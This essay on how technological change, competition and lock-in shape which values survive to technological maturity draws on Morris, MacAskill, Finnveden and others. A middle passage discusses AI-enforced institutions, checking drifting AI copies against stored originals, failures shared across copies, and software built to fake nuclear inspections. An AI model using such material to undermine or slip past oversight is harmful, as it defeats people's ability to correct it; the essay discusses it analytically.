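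Carlsmith includes deontological constraints, another name for side constraints, among the ways the strategy-stealing assumption might fail. An agent that will lie, cheat and steal has options that an honest one lacks. He also mentions strategies that cause suffering or tyranny, which some people would count as a direct loss and others wouldn't mind. He is wary of taking reassurance from the recent success of free societies, since a hundred years of data covers only a small sample of the possible ways to organise a society.

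People who refuse a step that has a good substitute can still copy the rest of a rival's strategy and lose little. A shared step has no substitute, so people who refuse it lose far more than Shulman's trillionth. The low-cost argument may therefore be right about most values but fail for the people whom premises 1 and 2 describe.

Carlsmith distinguishes two problems that people often confuse. The first is wasteful competition, such as an arms race. Both sides would rather spend the money on something else, so both would welcome an agreement they could trust, and he is fairly optimistic about such cases. The second, harder problem is competition that favours some values even when nobody is wasting anything by their own standards. His example is a "locust", a being that wants only to consume resources and expand as fast as it can. It might burn a whole galaxy to reach the next one 1% sooner.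 Its rivals can't persuade it to stop, because it is already doing what it wants.

Anyone who refuses a step may face either problem. If every country dislikes mass surveillance and adopts it only because it fears the others, they all have a reason to agree on a ban. But if one country dislikes it and the rest think it is harmless, the rest gain nothing from a ban in itself, so the objector would have to offer them something in return or force them to comply.

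Carlsmith thinks the best futures would probably require some limits on competition, at least to restrain locusts, but he finds such limits frightening. They might include bans on creating certain kinds of mind, or on growing or arming beyond a certain point.

### When a bargain could compensate the refuser

People who refuse a step might agree to let others take it in return for a guaranteed share of the future. Their rivals will accept only if the refusers have something to offer, such as land, labour or an end to resistance. Both sides must also be able to trust the agreement.

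Suppose two equally strong societies dispute 100 units of resources. A war would destroy 20 units and give the other 80 to the winner. Each side has an even chance of winning, so each expects 40 units from fighting. Both would do better with any division that gives each more than 40, such as an equal split of 50 each.

If one side then refuses a step and grows at 2% while the other grows at 3%, after a century the slower side will have 27% of their combined strength. If its chance of winning a war is also 27%, it now expects about 22 units from fighting and its rival expects about 58, so the rival would gain by breaking the agreement. Assadi calls this a commitment problem and gives a similar example, in which a country that receives most of the disputed resources in a settlement may use them to make new demands.

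Refusers are therefore in the strongest position before they fall behind, but they need their rivals' promises to hold afterward, when those promises are least reliable. Because both sides know this, the refusers may even prefer to fight early, while their chances are still good.

Assadi describes several devices that might make promises more reliable. Jon Hovi and his collaborators have proposed that countries joining an environmental treaty deposit large sums in advance, which they would lose if they broke it. A treaty that protects refusers could require the same, but the deposit would have to grow with the depositor's wealth, because after 500 years of unequal growth, a sum that once seemed huge might be trivial to the richer side.

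A more speculative proposal is for rivals to jointly build robots that would enforce the treaty automatically. Each side would have to be sure that the other hadn't tampered with them. Participants in a 2015 programming contest wrote software that looked honest but secretly gave false results in an imaginary nuclear inspection. The winning program could make an object with very little nuclear material pass as a warhead, so a country could get credit for dismantling weapons it had never built.

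The two sides also need to agree on how strong each is. Assadi points out that a country may be unable to prove its strength without weakening itself. For example, showing that its nuclear forces would survive an attack may require revealing where they are. Better ways to prove a claim without disclosing the details might help, but technology could also make deception easier.

Refusers have more bargaining power if a step requires everyone's cooperation. A world police force, for example, may not work if even one large country stays out, so that country could demand a great deal for joining. A country that won't use altered embryos has less bargaining power, because its refusal doesn't stop its neighbours from using them. Bargaining power of this kind only helps refusers who would join if offered enough.

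A side constraint can also limit how its holders can bargain. A pacifist society can't threaten war, so its rivals know they can safely ignore its demands. A church that considers it wrong to play any part in altering embryos might be unable to accept a share of the profits from it. Refusers who ask for little are the easiest to satisfy. A civilisation with thousands of times our resources could let a monastery keep its valley and give up almost nothing, and might do so out of kindness, but the monks would have no say in what happened outside the valley.

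## How taking the steps changes the values of those who take them

The monks in their valley keep their values but lose their influence. People who take every step may have the opposite problem, because by the time they reach technological maturity they may no longer want what they set out to get. Under Premise 4, the values people hold at maturity will last, but this helps those who set out only if those are the values they started with.

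### Replacement and conversion

Values can change by selection or by transformation. In selection, which premise 3 describes, the holders of one set of values die out or dwindle while people with other values multiply. In transformation, the same people, or their children, come to want something different. Assadi's account of how farming spread involves both. Some foragers died, which is selection, while others took up farming and probably came to think like farmers, which is transformation.

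Both processes can leave the same traces. Suppose 100 communities of equal size start irrigating their fields. In 80 of them people take orders from nobody, and in the other 20 they accept chiefs. Some centuries later, 80% of the population lives under chiefs. At least three histories could explain this:

| History | Growth of the 20 communities with chiefs | How many of the other 80 accept chiefs |
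|---|---|---|
| Selection only | Sixteenfold | None |
| Transformation only | None | 60 |
| Both | Fourfold | 48 |

In 1970 the geneticist George Price published a formula that divides such a change between its causes. In the mixed history, faster growth alone would have raised the share under chiefs from 20% to 50%, and conversions account for the other 30 points. But the formula requires knowing who descended from whom, so an archaeologist who has found only the chiefs' houses can't tell the three histories apart.

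### Mr George's donkey

In 1982 the archaeologist Ian Morris was working near Assiros, a farming village in northern Greece, when an old man rode past on a donkey. His wife was walking beside him, carrying a heavy sack. When a student asked why she wasn't riding, the man replied that she didn't have a donkey.

Morris, in *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* (2015), tries to explain both the old man's answer and his own surprise at it. He thinks that the way a society captures energy determines how it can organise itself, and that each form of organisation favours certain values. He limits himself to ideas about hierarchy and violence:

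| Source of energy | Hierarchy | Violence |
|---|---|---|
| Wild plants and animals | Most people prefer equality | Fairly tolerant |
| Domesticated plants and animals | Most people prefer hierarchy | Less tolerant |
| Coal, oil and gas | Most people prefer equality of most kinds | Very intolerant |

Ranalli (2016) points out in *Fueling Value Change* that tolerance of violence falls throughout, while tolerance of hierarchy rises with farming and then declines. On this account, foragers who believed in equality would have lost that belief after taking up farming. Their descendants would have recovered it some ten thousand years later without knowing that anyone had held it before.

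Danaher summarises Morris's reasons. Foragers can't count on finding food, so they share it when they have it. Before machinery, farmers needed a great deal of manual labour, often from slaves, and came to see inequality as right. They also passed land down through families, so they prized chastity in women. Fossil fuels made it possible to support large, mobile populations of specialists, and in those societies political and sexual equality worked better, though inequality of wealth declined less.

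Morris told Wiblin and Harris (2022), in *#134*, an episode of the 80,000 Hours podcast, that energy determines what people gain and lose from their decisions. He doesn't claim that it forces anyone to believe anything. He thinks nineteenth-century Britons gave more people the vote partly because they saw that sharing power helped them use their new wealth. By the end of that century, people who still defended slavery had begun to look like crackpots. He considers the correlations very strong but accepts that their cause is still debatable.

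Morris's evidence comes from archaeology, written history and anthropologists' reports of recent foragers and farmers. It is better evidence of behaviour than of belief. *Each Age Gets the Bloodshed it Needs* (2016), LSE's announcement of one of his lectures, puts the average person's chance of dying violently at 10–20% twenty thousand years ago and under 1% today. Even if those figures are right, they don't show that people's attitudes changed as much as their circumstances. He attributes the decline to governments that frightened their subjects into keeping the peace, and people who avoid violence out of fear may still think revenge is honourable.

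### The replies

Morris first presented the theory in lectures at Princeton in 2012, and his book includes four replies. Pitetti (2017), in *Ian Morris. Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels*, a review of the book, describes several exchanges. The classicist Richard Seaford objected that classical Athens was a farming society that doesn't fit the model and is too important to dismiss as a minor qualification. Athenian citizens governed themselves as equals, although they excluded women and kept slaves. The historian Jonathan Spence found the picture bland, with no sense of what life in these societies was like. Morris answered that all scholarship simplifies, and what matters is how much simplification a question requires.

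That is a fair answer to Spence but a weaker one to Seaford. Athens kept its democracy for most of two centuries, until the kingdom of Macedon suppressed it in 322 BC. Morris could say that competition eventually removes such exceptions. But if a farming society can be democratic for that long, farming permits more than one set of values, at least until a stronger neighbour intervenes.

Seaford also accused Morris of treating competition and efficiency, which modern capitalists prize, as the forces behind all cultural change. In *Eternal Values, Evolving Values, and the Value of the Self*, the philosopher Christine Korsgaard (2015) disputed Morris's theory of values itself. The novelist Margaret Atwood discussed the future of energy.

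Pitetti adds an objection based on one of Morris's own stories. As graduate students in Kenya, Morris and his companion were determined not to behave like colonial anthropologists with underpaid servants. They soon found they couldn't cope and hired local women to fetch water and cook. Morris thinks this shows farming conditions producing farming values. Pitetti replies that Kenya belongs to the same fossil-fuel economy as England, and that Morris already depended on poorly paid foreigners before he went to Kenya, where he could see them.

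The economist Robin Hanson accepts most of Morris's history but doubts that one mechanism explains all of it. In his Overcoming Bias post *Ian Morris on Foragers, Farmers, Industry, & Ems*, he argues that selection could easily have shaped foragers and farmers. They were so poor that a small advantage could let one group replace another, and they had hundreds or thousands of generations. Industrial societies have had fewer than a dozen, and most of their members are too rich for scarcity to eliminate them. Their low birth rates are also hard to explain as an adaptation.

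According to Hanson, the World Values Survey, which has asked people in many countries about their beliefs since 1981, gives little sign that successful nations are displacing others. He thinks that the same people change their values as they get richer, and that human values may always have depended on wealth. Ronald Inglehart, the political scientist who founded the survey, attributed more of the change to young people who grew up in security and gradually outnumbered their elders. Under either explanation, a community survives but loses its old values, so modern value change looks much more like transformation than selection.

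### What prosperity permits

Wealth might change values by pushing people towards particular beliefs or by removing an obstacle to them. In *The Evolution of Moral Progress*, the philosophers Allen Buchanan and Russell Powell defend the second view for inclusive morality, which extends concern to foreigners, strangers and animals. They argue that people tend to confine their concern to their own group when they face scarcity, disease or hostile outsiders. With a surplus of goods and reasonable physical security, people can extend their concern further, but they still need arguments, institutions and reformers to bring them to do so. They can also narrow their concern again if a demagogue persuades them that they are in danger.

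The history of slavery fits this account better than one in which technology alone drives the change. Danaher suggests it is probably no accident that abolition came after the Industrial Revolution began, since machines reduced the need for slave labour. But mechanised mills at first increased demand for cotton picked by slaves, and the enslaved population of the United States grew from about 700,000 in 1790 to nearly four million in 1860. Industry may eventually have made abolition economically feasible, but people still had to fight for it.

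Buchanan and Powell's view is more hopeful than Morris's for a value system on its way to technological maturity. If prosperity only widens the choice of values, a society can grow rich and keep much of what it believed before. On Morris's view, it will face steady pressure to believe whatever suits its source of energy.

### One pill, several changes

Much writing on technology and morals assumes that a whole society swaps one set of values for another. Nickel (2025), in *A Pluralistic Model of Technology-Driven Value Change*, calls this the Simple Change Model and rejects it as a general account. The usual example is the contraceptive pill, after which people supposedly gave up chastity and fidelity for sexual freedom. Even in this simple story, the pill is one of several influences. Women had worked in wartime factories, religion was losing authority, and some people had come to see the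 old rules as oppressive.

The pill also affected groups differently. Many American evangelicals never adopted the new sexual values. Black Americans had only recently regained control over having children after slavery, and the pill reached them alongside forced sterilisation, in a campaign that stigmatised Black fertility. Nickel calls this differential change, since the groups began with different values and moved to different ones.

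He also describes emergent change, in which people acquire values for a new activity without giving up old ones. His example is a teenager in 1990s California who spends his evenings online and learns to value anonymity and open access. His parents don't understand computers and keep their existing beliefs. The new values haven't replaced the old ones yet, though the two may clash once the internet affects everyone.

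Nickel admits that his categories need testing against more cases. If they hold up, two groups could take the same step and end up with values further apart than before, and a group could gain new values from a step without losing any. A change in behaviour is also weak evidence that people's values have changed. When nearly everyone adopts a new form of address, for example, some people use it only because the old one now sounds odd.

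### Which future values are worth considering?

Danaher wants to study such changes before they happen. He calls this "axiological futurism", after axiology, the theory of value. He begins with a map of the values a civilisation might hold, then asks how people might move from one region of it to another. They can add or drop a value, change who counts morally, or rank their existing values differently. New ideas and new material conditions can both cause these moves, and he expects each to affect the other. He compares the exercise to scenario planning and doesn't claim to predict anything.

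His own sketch replaces Morris's three sources of energy with three kinds of intelligence: that of individuals, of groups working together, and of machines. He pictures them as the corners of a triangle, with each society somewhere inside it. A society that invests mainly in tools for self-reliant individuals would tend to reward individual responsibility, while one that invests in collective problem-solving would tend towards different values, so in choosing its technologies a society also partly chooses its values. A commenter on LessWrong's review of *Foragers, Farmers, and Fossil Fuels* doubts that past changes in values would look like movement around this triangle. The abolition of slavery, for example, has no obvious place in it.

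The full map would be enormous. Danaher mentions a world in which the only recognised good is the pleasure of scratching one's knees, and says we can safely ignore it. Hopster asks what justifies ignoring it. He proposes that a future value counts as a realistic possibility only if it is compatible with what we know and has positive support, such as a historical precedent or a mechanism we understand. The knee-scratching world fails this test because nothing supports it. An unlikely possibility can still pass. For example, climate scientists have called a collapse of the Atlantic current system this century very unlikely, but Hopster would count it as realistic.

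He also thinks Danaher relies too much on philosophers' existing lists of goods. Hardly anyone spoke of sustainability as a value until the last decades of the twentieth century, and privacy used to concern physical space more than information. Values can also disappear. In England, having a child outside marriage was a grave moral matter in 1900 and is barely one now.

Which possibilities are realistic depends on a society's current state, since each change makes some more realistic and others less. Hopster's test is therefore useful for the next few decades but much less useful for technological maturity, which may come only after many changes that nobody can yet describe. Someone who applied the test carefully in 1700, for example, would probably not have identified sustainability as a possible future value.

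### Minds that employers can copy

Assadi describes a future in which competition changes values much faster. He imagines that digital minds become the world's main inhabitants and decision-makers. People can easily copy these minds and modify them for particular tasks. Under uncontrolled competition, the minds might evolve to concentrate better, to enjoy their work more or to be more afraid of doing it badly. Goals that didn't help them compete might gradually disappear, as the feet of whales' ancestors did. In an extreme version that Assadi takes from Bostrom, the minds lose conscious experience because it has no economic use.

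Suppose one mind in a million cares about nothing but its job, and each time employers decide which minds to copy, the number of such minds grows by 10% relative to the rest. These minds make up half the population after about 145 rounds of copying. If employers make copies once a month, this takes about 12 years. With human generations of 25 years, the same change would take about 3,600 years.

Selection and transformation are hard to separate. When an employer edits a mind and copies it a thousand times, the edit is transformation and the copying is selection. Either way, the minds that end up in charge may want things almost nobody wanted before, unless people had used the same technology to keep their values fixed.

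Assadi calls such scenarios "admittedly highly speculative". Nobody has built such minds, and nobody knows whether competition among them would go unchecked. By Hopster's standard the case has some support, because selection among copies that vary is a well-understood mechanism, but the assumption that such minds will exist and run the world is weaker.

### Do different routes produce different values?

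The number of paths matters less if every path changes people in the same way. Suppose each society has a score from 0 to 100 for how much hierarchy it accepts, and farming closes half the gap between that score and 80 each century. Two societies that start at 10 and 60 would be at about 78 and 79 after five centuries, even if they farmed different crops on different continents. With a thousand such paths, many societies might reach technological maturity, but they would hold very few sets of values.

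When technologies push attitudes in different directions, societies that adopt the same ones in a different order can end up with different attitudes. Suppose mass surveillance moves a society halfway to 80 and cheap printing moves it halfway to 20. Starting from 50, a society that gets surveillance first moves to 65 and then to 42.5. One that gets printing first moves to 35 and then to 57.5.

However, the difference might not last. If both technologies stay in use and keep pulling equally hard, both societies will drift back to 50. The order has a lasting effect only if people do something in the meantime that their successors can't easily undo, such as founding a state or rejecting the next technology.

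Values and refusals therefore affect each other. If the 5% chance of refusal in the earlier model falls by a tenth after every step, because people grow used to new technology, 64% of value systems get through a single route instead of 36%. More societies reach the end, but their values have moved away from those they started with. Living with a technology can also make people more likely to refuse it. After two centuries of industry, people began to treat carbon emissions as a moral matter, and some now refuse power stations that their grandparents welcomed.

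Some evidence suggests that routes matter. The economists Alberto Alesina, Paola Giuliano and Nathan Nunn found in 2013 that people whose ancestors farmed with ploughs have less equal views of women's roles today than people whose ancestors farmed with hoes. Ploughing takes upper-body strength, so men did more of the work in the fields. The LessWrong commenter argues that such differences among farming societies support Morris, because if a change of tools can alter values, a change in the whole energy supply should alter them more. But these differences also show that societies with the same source of energy can hold different values. *Carbon Democracy*, a 2011 book by Timothy Mitchell that Pitetti prefers to Morris's, makes a similar case about fossil fuels. Coal miners and railwaymen could cut off a country's energy by striking, which helped them win political rights. Oil flows through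 pipelines and needs fewer workers, so it gave workers less power.

Despite these differences, attitudes to women have become more egalitarian in many countries, both where people traditionally farmed with the plough and where they did not, much as Morris would expect. The route a society took seems to have affected how far and how fast attitudes changed more than the direction in which they changed.

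### Changes that people would endorse

Suppose a society reaches technological maturity with values its founders didn't hold, and everyone is glad of the change. If the founders would have been glad too, it seems odd to say that the path excluded their values. Most people don't think of abolition as a loss for slaveholding value systems.

If the people who reach advanced technology approve of their own values, that does little to show that those values are good. If Morris is right that each age gets the thought it needs, each age will also approve of the thought it has. Mr George rode a donkey while his wife walked, and he saw nothing in this that needed explaining. Likewise, a digital mind that evolved to love its work would be delighted with the history that produced it.

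Assadi avoids this by asking what the dominant actors would have chosen before competition began. That makes the earlier generation the judge, but its members may have been ignorant or cruel. The philosopher Nigel Pleasants, whom Nickel discusses, grew up in Britain in the 1960s and 1970s and absorbed many racist and homophobic attitudes. He no longer has them, and can't remember a moment when he gave them up. His younger self might have opposed the change, but perhaps only because he knew less.

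A better test is whether the earlier holders would have accepted the change if they had known the relevant facts and faced no penalty for refusing. A church passes if it accepts altered children because it has learned that they are healthy, but not if it gives way because its rivals are growing. The test also separates two kinds of convergence. Societies on different routes might come to agree because they all discovered the same thing, in which case they have lost nothing that they cared about on reflection. They might also agree because they all faced the same pressure, and the historical record could look identical in both cases.

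Before each step, a society can ask its members whether they approve of it, which is no longer possible once they have died. The Amish do something like this when they try out a new device, because they judge it by the values they held before it arrived. If they keep the device, the next bishop will have grown up with it and may judge later devices by different values.

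## Whether the values present at technological maturity would last

According to premise 4, only those who reach technological maturity shape the far future, and the values they hold at that point last. The first claim is false if people can determine the far future without reaching maturity, and the second is false if values keep changing afterwards. Amish values may shift a little with each new bishop, but a society at technological maturity might be able to prevent such changes, because its leaders need not die and it could choose what its children will want.

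### What counts as lock-in

In *AGI and Lock-in*, Finnveden, Riedel and Shulman (2023) call a feature of the world locked in at a certain time if its long-run outcome is notably uncertain before then and far fewer outcomes have more than a trivial chance afterwards. The probabilities are those of an imaginary observer who has watched millions of similar civilisations but still can't predict things like the weather. Human extinction is one example. Another would be groups of settlers leaving for distant stars in different directions, if this made worldwide agreement impossible from then on.

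They define global value lock-in in the same way. Before lock-in, powerful actors might end up with any of many different values. Afterwards, all of these actors hold values from a much smaller set, and it is very unlikely that any of them will adopt values outside it.

Other writers define the term more narrowly. According to *What is lock-in*, a post on the LessWrong forum, Stafforini and Vandermerwe call a property of the world locked in if it will very probably hold for a very long time. Riedel's earlier definition required a single AI-run agency with unchanging values at the top of the world order.

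Excluding values on the way to maturity can be lock-in under the broader definition even if the values in power keep changing afterwards. Suppose there are 1,000 value systems and a single route of 100 steps, with a 5% chance of refusal at each step. About six value systems would complete the route. These six might then take turns in power forever, with none lasting long and no single agency ruling. But as far as anyone could tell at the start, any of the 1,000 might have ended up in power, and now only six can. This is global value lock-in, provided that the other 994 don't return.

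In Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence*, the philosopher William MacAskill considers this the best definition of lock-in he knows, but he finds the term awkward. It suggests that nobody can escape, whereas a ruler may be able to change society and simply never want to. The line between lock-in and milder effects is also blurry, since people can disagree about how much uncertainty is "notable". He therefore prefers the term "persistent path-dependence", meaning effects that could easily not have happened, will probably last for a meaningful fraction of civilisation's lifetime, and predictably change how good we should expect the future to be.

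Critics have complained that he offers much less support for the last condition than for the others. Immortal rulers, for example, would certainly affect the future, but they might make it better by learning from their mistakes. Premise 4 does not need this condition, because it concerns which values have influence, whether or not they are good.

Whether history could have gone differently matters more. If only one path leads to maturity, the 994 would have failed however history had gone. The imaginary observer would have known this from the start, so there would have been no uncertainty to remove. The exclusion of the 994 would then be persistent but not path-dependent. If several paths lead to maturity, their exclusion could be both persistent and path-dependent.

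### How values could persist

MacAskill discusses seven developments that could make values last. Only one of them strictly requires technological maturity:

| Development | Could it act before maturity? |
|---|---|
| Institutions that advanced AI enforces | Yes, once AI can do what people do |
| Very long lives | Yes, once people can stop ageing or copy minds |
| Designed successors | Yes, once people can control what a new mind will want |
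| Self-modification | Yes, but it takes a detailed understanding of minds |
| An end to disruptive invention | No, though invention may slow down earlier |
| Concentrated power | Yes, and it needs no new technology |
| Settlement of star systems that are easy to defend | Yes, but later weapons might undo it |

To set up the first, a world government or dominant country would write a constitution and train an AI system to understand and enforce it. The system would run the army and police, or at least the machines that do their work. The government would store copies of the system in many places so no local accident could destroy them all. As the working copies learned and changed, the government could reload the original and ask whether it still approved of them. MacAskill compares this to summoning the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton to explain the American constitution. Two countries could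 enforce a treaty in the same way if each could inspect the other's machines.

Keeping several copies also protects against random errors. If each copy has a 1% chance of developing an error between checks, and the government goes by the majority, three copies give the wrong answer at most about three times in 10,000. With five copies, this happens about once in 100,000 times.

This works only if the copies fail independently, as faulty hardware usually does. A bad argument could mislead all of them at once. For example, if the system's job is to protect a religion and somebody invents a misreading of scripture that exploits a flaw in its reasoning, every copy may accept the misreading.

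Finnveden and colleagues suggest that, as a precaution, the institution could give fresh copies the same evidence in different orders and compare their verdicts, or have copies that know less question those that know more. As a last resort, it could avoid unsettling arguments altogether, even if that ended progress in philosophy. They think it more likely than not that a society could remain stable for a trillion years, though they leave open whether anyone would build one. They also assume that people will learn how to give AI systems the goals they intend, which nobody can yet do reliably.

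Long lives would let the same people stay in charge. MacAskill imagines Stalin copying his mind in the 1950s until every member of the Politburo, the police and the army was a copy of him. Ending ageing alone might do much less to keep rulers in power. Finnveden and colleagues mention an analysis by Anders Sandberg in which the average dictator would rule only four years longer without ageing, presumably because most dictators lose power in other ways. But they also cite Bryan Caplan, who considers succession by far the biggest source of ideological change in the communist Soviet Union and China.

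Rulers who could design their subjects would have little need for secret police, since they could make people who loved the regime. Even in a free society, parents who chose their children's values might pass on their own moral mistakes. The physicist Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. MacAskill wonders whether moral progress also depends on this turnover between generations.

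Adults might fix their own beliefs too. A believer could make himself incapable of doubting his religion, and a strict community might expect all its members to do so. This would suit many groups with a side constraint, because their members could no longer give up the constraint under pressure. But a church that forbids anyone to redesign human beings couldn't use either method. Some value systems reject some of the best tools for preserving values, so the groups that accept these tools have a further advantage.

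Space settlement could make a short delay permanent. MacAskill says a few minutes or hours of the sun's total output would probably be enough to send small spacecraft at close to the speed of light to every star system in the Milky Way and to other galaxies. The machines on board could build industry on arrival and wait for instructions.

In the earlier growth example, the slower of two societies reached maturity 115 years after the faster one and then had equal resources. That result changes if star systems belong to whoever gets there first. If the faster society launches its ships at maturity, the slower one's ships, travelling at the same speed, will arrive 115 years late at every star. An auction of star systems would favour whoever was richest at the time. Another way of dividing them might give latecomers a share, but only if the early arrivals agreed.

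Early claims to territory last only if they stay easy to defend. Castles and trenches gave protection until attackers found ways to overcome them, and attackers could likewise find a way to overcome the defenses of a star system settled before technological maturity.

### Lock-in escape velocity

A government doesn't need all this technology at the start. MacAskill imagines a world government whose leaders can be fairly sure of holding power for only 10 years. They use those years to secure another 20, and those to secure another 40. He calls this "lock-in escape velocity", because leaders who extend their hold on power faster than time passes may never lose it.

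At this rate, 17 stages cover more than a million years. If the leaders had a 90% chance of success at every stage, their chance of completing all 17 would be only 17%. If their chance of failure instead started at 10% and halved with each stage, their chance of never losing power would be about 81%. The argument therefore depends on leaders becoming more secure with each stage, as they might if each brought better technology for staying in power.

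The decisive moment could then come well before anyone has the means to preserve values for a million years. MacAskill suggests that the founding of the United States may have been such a moment. The founders' liberal ideas have survived in recognisable form for about 250 years. If the United States were the first country to build superintelligence, and based the institutions that followed on those ideas, the founders would have shaped the very long run without having any of the technology that made this possible.

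Leaders might also start the process without meaning to. According to Finnveden and colleagues, a group that doesn't want to fix its values could begin by making society more stable in other ways. Over several centuries of reflection, its members might become so confident in their views that they would be very unlikely ever to change them.

In Forethought's *The trajectory of the future could soon get set in stone*, a summary of his essay, MacAskill puts the chance that an intelligence explosion, a period in which AI drives extremely fast technological progress, begins within ten years at over one in three. Many of the seven developments would arrive close together during such a period. If he is wrong about the speed, they might arrive centuries apart, which would give people more time to undo each one.

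### Would the effects wash out?

History gives strong reason to doubt that the values present at technological maturity would last. Empires have fallen, religions have split, and children have usually disagreed with their parents about some things. Many people who care about the very long run conclude that the effects of present events, other than extinction, will eventually fade.

Small risks add up over long periods. A society with a 1% chance of abandoning its values each century has a 37% chance of keeping them for 10,000 years, but less than one chance in 20,000 of keeping them for 100,000 years. To have an even chance of keeping them for a million years, it would have to reduce the risk to about one in 14,000 per century, and no institution has existed long enough to show that it is this reliable.

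Finnveden and colleagues reply that past governments changed for reasons that may not apply in future. Foreigners invaded, leaders grew old, new technologies favoured new values, and subjects rebelled. A world government with loyal machines, ageless leaders and nothing left to invent would face none of these problems. But values can also change through persuasion. The Roman Empire became Christian in the fourth century although nobody had conquered it and its technology had hardly changed. The emperors' support and the religion's appeal both mattered a great deal, and a stable government would have to guard against both.

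Holden Karnofsky, who argues that this could be the most important century in history, acknowledged in *Weak point in "most important century"* (2021) that his argument for lock-in was "pretty hand-wavy" and had no in-depth technical report behind it. *AGI and Lock-in* has since filled much of that gap, but it mainly addresses whether lock-in is feasible, with little on how likely it is.

Another reply to the objection is that a society with any fixed chance each year of entering a permanent condition will almost certainly enter one eventually. With a chance of 0.1% a year, the probability is 63% after 1,000 years and more than 99% after 5,000. Constant change in the past is therefore compatible with permanent stability later. But if the change stops only thousands of years after technological maturity, the values that last may be very different from those people held at maturity.

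One reader of MacAskill's summary asked what would happen if several immortal rulers or AI institutions had conflicting values. They might fight forever, or until one destroyed the rest, and natural selection would continue among them. The future would then be no more settled than the evolution of life on Earth. This seems right unless something restrains the rivals, such as a treaty they can't break or one of the conditions Assadi thinks could end competition.

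Wars among the survivors would do little to restore value systems that had already dropped out, and might eliminate more. The washing-out objection is therefore stronger against the claim that the winners keep their values than against the claim that the losers' values stay excluded. The second claim fails only if someone adopts the losers' values again.

### Would people come to agree?

Exclusion would matter less if everyone would reach the same conclusions after enough thought, because the survivors would then arrive at the views that the excluded groups would have reached. MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse examine this possibility in Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), asking whether most people with power would accept the correct moral view and want to act on it.

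The standard is high because the question is whether people would achieve what MacAskill (2025), in *Better Futures*, calls a "mostly-great" future, one with at least half the value of the best future humanity could feasibly reach. But Premise 4 would be doubtful if people merely agreed, even on something mistaken.

MacAskill and Moorhouse don't find present agreement very reassuring. People with different worldviews all want health and wealth, largely because both are useful for almost any goal (instrumental convergence). Once a society has plenty of both, its members may disagree much more about what to use them for. Similarly, two people who walk from the same place in different directions will still be close together after ten metres, but could be far apart after a hundred miles.

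Some agreement also results from pressure. The American government had been pressing the Mormon Church to give up polygamy when the church's president announced a revelation against it in 1890. Most Mormons now disapprove of the practice.

They also don't think better reasoning would necessarily produce agreement. If objective moral truths exist, they may be so strange that people who learned them wouldn't want to act on them. If none exist, then to agree, people would have to settle a huge number of details in the same way, such as which experiences are best and how much each is worth. There is no obvious reason why they would, even if none of them made a mistake.

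A more hopeful view is that people who want to do what is right, whatever that turns out to be, should gradually come to agree if they share all their evidence. But someone who loves forests and someone who loves deserts can know all the same facts and still want different things. MacAskill and Moorhouse suspect that most people are more like the forest lover and the desert lover, and have little interest in what they would believe after a million years of reflection.

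They also doubt the popular idea that humans would agree with each other but not with aliens or AI systems, because shared human preferences seem too vague to settle so many details. They think it more likely either that there would be almost no agreement, or that something about morality itself would lead very different kinds of mind to the same view.

Wide agreement would weaken the case for lasting differences in values. Finnveden and colleagues accept that if all institutions that took philosophy seriously came to behave in much the same way, only institutions that refused to investigate some questions could preserve distinctive values.

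Later agreement might not satisfy a group with a side constraint. For example, the survivors might eventually conclude that altering human embryos had been wrong and adopt the rule of a church that had refused to do it, but by then everyone alive might be descended from altered embryos.

### How excluded values might return

A value system that disappeared before technological maturity could find new followers afterward. It would be easier to follow then, because society would already have taken the step it forbids. For example, if no rivals remained, people could ban altering embryos without falling behind anyone. They could keep the good health they had inherited from earlier alterations, much as Catholics could accept COVID-19 vaccines developed or tested using cell lines from aborted fetuses.

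But people can revive a value system only if they know what its values were. Scholars know little of the Druids' unwritten teachings, for example. The Cathars, a Christian sect in southern France, did have books. MacAskill writes that Pope Innocent III launched a crusade against them in 1209 that killed about 200,000 people, and that Catharism had disappeared from Europe by 1350. It has had no large revival in the nearly seven centuries since. The Church achieved this with swords and courts, so excluding a value system for a long time can take much less technology than preserving one.

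Future groups may be able to leave better records of their values than past groups could. Finnveden and colleagues note that we can't ask the people who wrote the Bible about moral problems that arose after their time, but a stored mind could answer such questions. A group that expected to fall behind might leave a stored mind as its advocate. The advocate's chance of persuading the winners would depend on whether they had already made themselves, or their children, unable to change their views.

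If some of the refusers survive, they could also trade. MacAskill and Moorhouse describe a multi-millionaire who wants to own every Roman coin with a portrait of Julius Caesar. He might acquire most of them despite having a tiny fraction of the world's wealth, because few other people want them as much. Similarly, people with conventional ideas of a good life might be content with the Milky Way and leave the other galaxies to people who want as much happiness as possible. Both groups would then get nearly everything they wanted.

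The Center on Long-Term Risk's *Gains from Trade through Compromise* describes a conflict between deep ecologists, who want to preserve wild nature, and animal welfarists, who want to end the suffering of wild animals. If each side has an even chance of complete victory, which it values at 100, its expected value is 50. They could instead agree to remove 60% of the suffering animals, starting with those the ecologists care about least. Each side might value this at about 60, and neither would risk losing everything.

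Refusers could be in a good position to make such deals, because they often care intensely about something that others consider minor. A church with a millionth of the galaxy's resources might be able to pay everyone else to stop altering embryos. MacAskill and Moorhouse think superintelligent AI could make contracts that nobody can break, which would remove one obstacle refusers face today.

The same strong feelings make refusers easy to threaten. A rival could threaten to alter billions of embryos unless the church gave up its remaining wealth. MacAskill and Moorhouse worry that if people carried out even a small share of such threats, the harm could outweigh much of the good in the future. Trade also becomes less promising if a few people hold all the power, or if a majority can ban whatever it doesn't value. A value system that nobody holds also has no one to trade on its behalf.

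### If the whole world refuses

People who refuse to take a step toward advanced technology lose influence when others take it. But everyone might refuse the same step, either because they agree about it or because a dominant power forbids it. If every path to maturity requires that step, the world will never reach maturity. Researchers could continue for a while with work that didn't depend on that step, but eventually they would run out of things to discover. Technological development would then have effectively ceased, so Bostrom's completion conjecture would not apply.

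In such a world, people who had stopped short of maturity would decide what happened to the Earth, so the first claim in premise 4 would be false. By leaving the stars alone, they would also decide what happened to nearly all the resources that humans could otherwise have reached.

Stopping might even make their values easier to preserve, because people who give up growth and new technology meet fewer situations that their values don't cover. Finnveden and colleagues are especially confident that a civilisation could remain stable on Earth for millions of years, because it could do so while stagnating completely. But they assume that the civilisation has AI able to do whatever humans can. If the world refuses to build advanced AI, each generation would have to persuade the next to keep the ban, perhaps with the same 1% risk of failure per century that made lasting a million years so unlikely.

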